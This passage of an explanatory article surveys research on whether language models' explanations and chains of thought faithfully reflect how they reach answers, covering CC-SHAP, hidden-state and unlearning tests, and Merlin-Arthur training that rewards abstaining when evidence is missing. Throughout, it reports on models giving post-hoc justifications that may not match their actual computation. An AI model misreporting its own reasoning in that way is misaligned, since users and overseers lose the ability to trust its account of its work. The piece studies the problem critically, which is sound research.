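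Because the tests disagree, none of these percentages can be treated on its own as a model's faithfulness. Some of the tests may still be valid, though agreement wouldn't have shown that, since they could all have shared a flaw.

CC-SHAP agrees only weakly with the other tests, so it doesn't settle the matter. It agreed most with the counterfactual edits test, but even there the correlation was at least 0.1 in only 23 of 55 combinations of model and task. With 100 examples, a correlation of 0.1 can easily arise by chance.

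Some of the older tests also do poorly on newer models. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) compares their results with labels for individual chains of thought, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect agreement. On logic questions, the adding-mistakes test scored between 6 and 30 across four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and early answering scored between −15 and 13. Parcalabescu and Frank would question whether anyone could know that the labels were right.

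### Models that take images

In *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (2024), presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, Parcalabescu and Frank extended the work to models that answer questions about pictures. They tested four open models with 7 billion parameters each: BakLLaVA, two versions of LLaVA-NeXT, and the newer mPLUG-Owl3.

The paper combines CC-SHAP with MM-SHAP, Parcalabescu and Frank's earlier measure of how much a model relies on each kind of input. MM-SHAP divides the image into patches, computes a Shapley value for every patch and every text token, and adds up the absolute values. The text's share of the total is the model's reliance on text. They match the number of patches roughly to the length of the text so that neither input dominates merely because it has more pieces.

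When the models answered questions from VQA, a standard set of questions about pictures, text accounted for 85% to 97% of the contributions. When they explained their answers, the share of text fell by 1 to 30 percentage points across the tasks, and it fell further for chains of thought than for post-hoc explanations. Parcalabescu and Frank consider this inconsistent, and ask why a model that hardly used the image to answer would use it more to justify a decision it has already made.

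This is a good reason for suspicion, particularly since such models can often guess the answer from the wording of the question, but it isn't proof. A person who says "two" when asked how many dogs are in a photograph will naturally describe the photograph in more detail when asked why.

On VALSE, a benchmark where models must tell correct captions from slightly altered ones, the three older models had negative CC-SHAP scores and mPLUG-Owl3 had positive ones. Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that most of these models are less self-consistent than the text-only models in the bank. But two of the three older models had positive scores when they answered in their own words, so the conclusion depends on the format of the task.

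The older tests worked poorly on free-form answers, often giving scores of 0% or 100%. In one example, BakLLaVA answered that a horse was "on the sidewalk". After the researchers inserted the irrelevant words "trial and error", it gave the more accurate answer "city intersection". Parcalabescu and Frank point out that nobody can tell from the answers whether the model meant the same thing both times.

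### Evaluations by other researchers

Parcalabescu and Frank hold that there is no ground truth for faithfulness. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) tried to create one in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*. They give two copies of a model different false beliefs, for example that Rihanna is a researcher in the first copy and that she is a lawyer in the second. Both copies should answer no when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "she is a researcher" is faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second. A good measure should give the faithful explanation the higher score, which random guessing would do half the time.

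They tested CC-SHAP and six other measures on Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, two open models from 2024. None did significantly better than 0.5 on every task with both models. The paraphrasing test came closest, scoring above 0.5 in all eight cases, but significantly so in only five. On fact-checking questions like the one about Rihanna, CC-SHAP rated the faithful explanation higher in 54% to 60% of pairs. This is probably the fairest figure, because a separate check suggested that the false beliefs had taken hold best on this task. On analogies, CC-SHAP scored 0.90 and 0.94 with Gemma but only 0.35 and 0.32 with Qwen. The same check suggested that the false beliefs had mostly failed to take hold there, so it is unclear which explanation was faithful.

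CC-SHAP easily beat the other two measures of post-hoc explanations, one of which, counterfactual edits, scored zero throughout. Much of that lead comes from Zaman and Srivastava counting ties as losses, since a pass-or-fail test usually gives both explanations the same mark. When they gave the filler-token test a graded score instead, its result for Qwen on fact-checking rose from 0.008 to 0.824. They left CC-SHAP out of their experiments on larger models because it was too slow.

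In the main version of the experiment, Zaman and Srivastava put the false facts into the prompt and supplied prepared explanations. This is a weakness, because the measures were not judging what a model had written about itself. Scores were generally lower when Qwen wrote its own explanations. Still, the method offers a way to check a measure without relying on another measure, which Parcalabescu and Frank had thought impossible.

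*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* raises an objection to Shapley values themselves. Hiding random tokens leaves fragments unlike anything the model normally reads, so its reaction to them may reveal little about how it handles whole sentences. To test this, the researchers replaced the illogical statement in ComVE questions with a logical one, which changed the model's answer. Shapley values ranked the replaced words above the rest in only 12% of these cases, whereas activation patching did so in nearly 95%. The gap is large, though the researchers were promoting a rival measure based on activation patching, and they concede that the replaced words need not always matter most.

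They also ran CC-SHAP on the Gemma 2 models. On common-sense questions, the 9-billion-parameter chat model scored 89 out of 100 and the 27-billion-parameter one scored 15, although both answered 76% of them correctly. Their own measure gave the two models 39 and 37.

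## Looking inside the model, and training it to answer from evidence

CC-SHAP is a small step towards examining a model's internals. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that nobody can judge whether a model's self-explanation is faithful without examining those internals, so they want tests that compare the explanation with the processes behind the answer, such as the weights and circuits that produced it. They offer no such test, and they admit that nobody knows how far the processes behind an answer and its explanation may differ before the explanation stops being faithful.

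Researchers can look inside a neural network, but it is difficult to know which of its numbers to compare with a sentence of English. Parcalabescu's dissertation calls neural networks "transparent boxes", and in Mariani's profile *Keeping AI Honest*, written for the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, she rejected the term "black box", saying "it's not black, it's white". Researchers can also wipe a language model's memory of a conversation and start again, whereas a mouse that gets an apple remembers it, which complicates the next experiment. Yet she said the network is "still impenetrable, because it's a pile of linear algebra".

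Two research groups that cite the 2024 paper's criticism have proposed ways of making that comparison.

### Erasing a reasoning step from the weights

If a tester deletes a fact from a chain of thought, the model may still supply it from its weights. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) try to remove the fact from the weights instead.

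They split a chain of thought into sentences. For each sentence, they train a separate copy of the model to assign that sentence a lower probability, while a second term in the training objective keeps the rest of the copy's output close to the original's. They change only one set of matrices, which earlier research identified as a store of facts, and target only content words, so the copy can still write fluent reasoning. The copy then answers the question again without writing any reasoning. If erasing any one sentence changes the answer, they count the whole chain of thought as faithful.

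Across four small open models and four multiple-choice datasets, between 22% and 71% of the chains passed. In 12 of the 16 combinations, more chains passed this test than the adding-mistakes test, so tests that edit the text may miss some faithful reasoning. The damage to the models was slight, as the copies still gave the same answers to at least 94% of other questions from the same dataset, and their scores on a general knowledge test barely changed.

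An unchanged answer could mean that the erasure failed, that the model had a second valid way to reach the answer, or that the explanation was unfaithful, so Tutek and colleagues call their figure a lower bound. They also had to leave out every question that the model answered differently with and without written reasoning, and those are the questions where the reasoning mattered most.

They are more confident, perhaps too confident, about answers that do change. In one of their examples, erasing the sentence that stated the answer made the answer less probable. Training a model to assign a low probability to "the answer is B" could easily have that effect, regardless of how the model had reached B. And since one sentence is enough to pass the test, the other sentences may have played no part in the answer.

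When people rated how well individual steps supported the answer, their ratings correlated only weakly (0.15) with the effect of erasing those steps. This fits Parcalabescu and Frank's view that human judges measure plausibility. Zaman and Srivastava also applied the erasure method to chains of thought that had failed the hint test, and *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) uses it too.

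### Looking for the explanation in the hidden states

Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2025) object in *NeuroFaith* that measures like CC-SHAP compare what contributed to an answer with what contributed to its explanation, but don't capture what the model was representing at the time. They look for that in the hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next.

In one of their examples, the question is which country the director of the film *Persona* comes from. To answer, a model has to identify the director as Ingmar Bergman and then his home country as Sweden. After the model answers and explains its answer, a second language model picks out the director named in the explanation. A tool called Patchscopes translates some of the first model's hidden states into words. If the director's name appears in any of these translations, the explanation counts as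 faithful.

Four open models answered only 7% to 22% of such questions correctly, and 48% to 69% of their explanations for those correct answers passed. The right intermediate name appeared in the hidden states for only 48% to 65% of the correct answers, which suggests that the models sometimes took a shortcut, such as associating the film directly with Sweden.

A name can be present in the hidden states without affecting the answer. Bhan and colleagues use a stronger version of the test on models that classify news articles and legal documents. They find the direction in the hidden states that corresponds to a concept such as "business", gradually subtract it, and measure whether the chosen answer becomes less probable. An explanation's score is the share of the concepts it names whose subtraction has this effect. For correct answers, the average score ranged from 53% to 96%, depending on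 the model and dataset.

The score covers only what the explanation mentions. If the housing model relied on both the heating and the exclamation marks but its explanation mentioned only the heating, the explanation would still get full marks. The results also depend on where the researchers look and how well their tools read the hidden states, since a missing name may only mean that Patchscopes failed to find it. The new measure did better than two older kinds of measure in six of nine settings. Bhan and colleagues have not yet applied it to chains of thought.

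Neither method resolves Parcalabescu and Frank's doubt about how much difference is too much. Tutek and colleagues require only one influential sentence, and the film example requires only one matching hidden state. The researchers chose these thresholds, and stricter ones would give lower percentages.

Parcalabescu has also tried to change the models themselves, as one of four researchers behind the training method in *AtManRL* (Höth, Kersting and colleagues, 2026). The model earns one reward for correct answers and another for reasoning that influences them. To measure that influence, the method reduces the model's attention to every token of its written reasoning, then works out which tokens need their attention back for the answer to become probable again. On maths and general knowledge questions, this training made one 3-billion-parameter model's reasoning 44% to 46% shorter with almost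 no change in accuracy.

Shorter reasoning is not necessarily more faithful, and Höth and colleagues say they still have to test whether faithfulness improved. They call influence on the answer "necessary but not sufficient" for faithfulness, because text can affect an answer without describing how the model reached it. They also warn that the reward may discourage useful remarks such as "Wait, let me rethink".

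### Judging an explanation by its predictions

Mayne and colleagues score an explanation by how much it improves an observer's predictions of the model's answers in similar cases. If a model says it ruled out heart disease because the patient was young, the observer should expect a different answer for an older patient. They don't look inside the network, and they reject the idea that an explanation has to influence the answer.

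They took the similar cases from real records, mostly about health and business, and in most tests the two records differed in at most two features. Explanations raised the observers' accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points, which is the 11% to 37% of the possible improvement reported earlier. In a task about predicting income, explanations were more often badly misleading when a person's education or occupation changed, but not when sex, race or age did. Mayne and colleagues infer that the models mostly had trouble describing how they weighed the important features, rather than hiding a social bias.

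In an online summary of the paper, Mayne, Kang and colleagues distinguish an explanation that describes the model's reasoning from one that helped to produce the answer. They want to measure how well an explanation describes the reasoning, whether or not it influenced the answer. They argue that more capable models will do more of their reasoning before they write anything, so a test that requires the explanation to influence the answer will stop being useful. Höth and colleagues' condition can't apply to post-hoc explanations, which come too late to influence the answer.

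Mayne and colleagues' finding is the strongest case against dismissing self-explanations, but it doesn't answer Parcalabescu's objection. A model's own explanation predicted its behaviour slightly better than another model's explanation did, and they offer two possible reasons. The model may have some access to its own reasoning, or it may have learned facts about its usual behaviour during training. If it learned them in training, its explanation could be right that it gives weight to age without drawing on the computation behind the particular answer. The answer and the explanation would still come from separate processes, as Parcalabescu and Frank fear.

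So the method changes the question from how a model reached an answer to what it will do in similar cases, which may matter more to a hospital choosing a model. The method is less useful to a patient who has a single answer, because the gains are averages and some explanations misled every observer.

### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

Parcalabescu's work with Björn Deiseroth, Max Henning Höth and Kristian Kersting also changes the question. They study retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds documents and a language model answers from them. Heidelberg University's abstract for a talk on this work, *Scaling the Right Things*, describes trustworthiness as depending on where a model's knowledge comes from and whether evidence supports its answers.

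In *Bounding Hallucinations*, a 2026 post for Aleph Alpha, Parcalabescu gives the example of a buyer who notifies a supplier of a defect by signed letter 15 working days after finding it. The contract allows ten working days, so the notice is late. But if the software retrieves only the clause requiring written notice, a model may wrongly answer that the notice is in time because the letter meets that requirement.

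She argues that asking for a citation wouldn't reveal the problem. The model picks the quote after it has answered, so the quote can be genuine even if the answer came from memory or a guess. This repeats the objection to post-hoc explanations. The objection is weaker against a system that must quote before answering, although that quote would raise the same doubts as a chain of thought.

Her alternative is to train the model to notice when the evidence is missing. *Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method in full. The method takes its three roles from interactive proofs, a branch of complexity theory. Arthur is the language model. Merlin and Morgana are procedures that edit the document before Arthur receives it. Merlin keeps the sentences that support the correct answer and hides others, while Morgana hides the supporting sentences and leaves the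 rest. In the contract example, Merlin would keep the ten-day clause and Morgana would hide it. Arthur is not told which version it has.

The method finds the important sentences by blocking Arthur's attention to one sentence at a time and measuring how far the probability of the correct answer falls. It repeats this throughout training because the model's weak points change as it learns. Training rewards Arthur for answering from the original document and Merlin's version, and for abstaining on Morgana's, so Arthur does badly if it always answers or always abstains. Morgana's versions also provide the unanswerable questions, so nobody has to write them by hand.

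Completeness is how often Arthur answers correctly on Merlin's versions, and soundness is how often it avoids a wrong answer on Morgana's. For soundness, the 2025 paper accepts either abstaining or answering correctly, but Parcalabescu's post requires Arthur to abstain, since a correct answer without the evidence probably came from memory.

### The grounding score

From these two rates, Deiseroth and colleagues calculate a minimum for how much the answers depended on the document. They use only questions that the model gets right with the original document, so that the score doesn't mix grounding with general ability. They then treat each answer as simply right or wrong, which makes it worth at most one bit of information, as much as the result of a fair coin toss. With c for the completeness error and s for the soundness error:

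e = c + s ÷ (1 − c + s)

score = 1 − H(e), where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂ (1 − e)

If both errors are 2.5%, the effective error rate e is 5%. The uncertainty H(e) is then 0.29 bits, which leaves a score of 0.71. The score falls quickly as errors increase. If both are 10%, e is 20% and the score is 0.28.

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, three small models had soundness of 24% to 28% after standard training and 90% to 92% after Merlin-Arthur training. Their scores rose from 0 to between 0.31 and 0.37, and their accuracy on the original documents rose slightly. For one model on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the printed error rates give a score of about 0.55 after standard training and 0.44 after Merlin-Arthur training, but the paper reports 0.17 and 0.55, which can't come from those rates alone.

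The method blocks attention inside the network, but the score counts only correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, so by Parcalabescu and Frank's own distinction it measures behaviour. This is less of a drawback here because the claim is only that the answer depended on the document, which testers can check by changing the document. The score does not show that the model's explanations can be trusted or that the document is true. Parcalabescu points out that a model given misinformation will treat it as proof.

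Two of her other claims seem too strong. She writes that the number "applies to a single answer after the fact", but error rates from a test set measure how often a model relies on its documents and can't show whether it did so for a particular answer. She also says that a weak Morgana can only make the score too low. This happens when Morgana fails to hide the deciding sentence, because Arthur then answers correctly and the strict definition counts that as an error. But the score may be too high if Morgana hides the evidence and leaves nothing that tempts Arthur to answer, because abstaining is then easy.

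### A test on legal files

Parcalabescu told Mariani that a system with only 30% accuracy could still save work if its answers were trustworthy and it flagged every case it couldn't settle. Her post reports a test of this ability on German environmental and administrative law. Aleph Alpha was evaluating its own model, and she calls the test small and early.

The 100 questions came from the case file for a hydrogen pipeline. Each asked whether the project met a particular legal condition, and for 22 of them the file did not contain enough information to decide. All the models were told to abstain in such cases. Aleph Alpha's 30-billion-parameter model correctly abstained on 20 of the 22 after Merlin-Arthur training, while the same model trained on the same data without the protocol abstained on 11. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 each abstained on 16, and the newer Opus 5 abstained on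 6.

Each model answered each question only once. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 20 and 11, but it could explain the gap between 20 and 16. The training had not used this legal task, so the caution seems to have carried over from other data.

That caution also led the trained model to abstain on questions that the file did settle. It gave 5 wrong verdicts in the whole test and Opus 4.8 gave 15, yet Opus 4.8 had the highest overall accuracy, so the trained model must have abstained on at least ten such questions. Parcalabescu says the right balance depends on what a wrong answer costs a business compared with a missing one.

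One question was whether the project qualified for an exemption from nature-protection rules. An applicant has to request the exemption and show either that an overriding public interest makes it necessary or that refusal would cause unreasonable hardship. The file mentioned a public interest in hydrogen pipelines generally but established neither ground for this exemption. The trained model correctly abstained, giving as a reason that nothing in the file showed anyone had applied for or received an exemption. But according to the post, the file does contain a request for an exemption for a protected landscape, so the model's reason was at least partly wrong.
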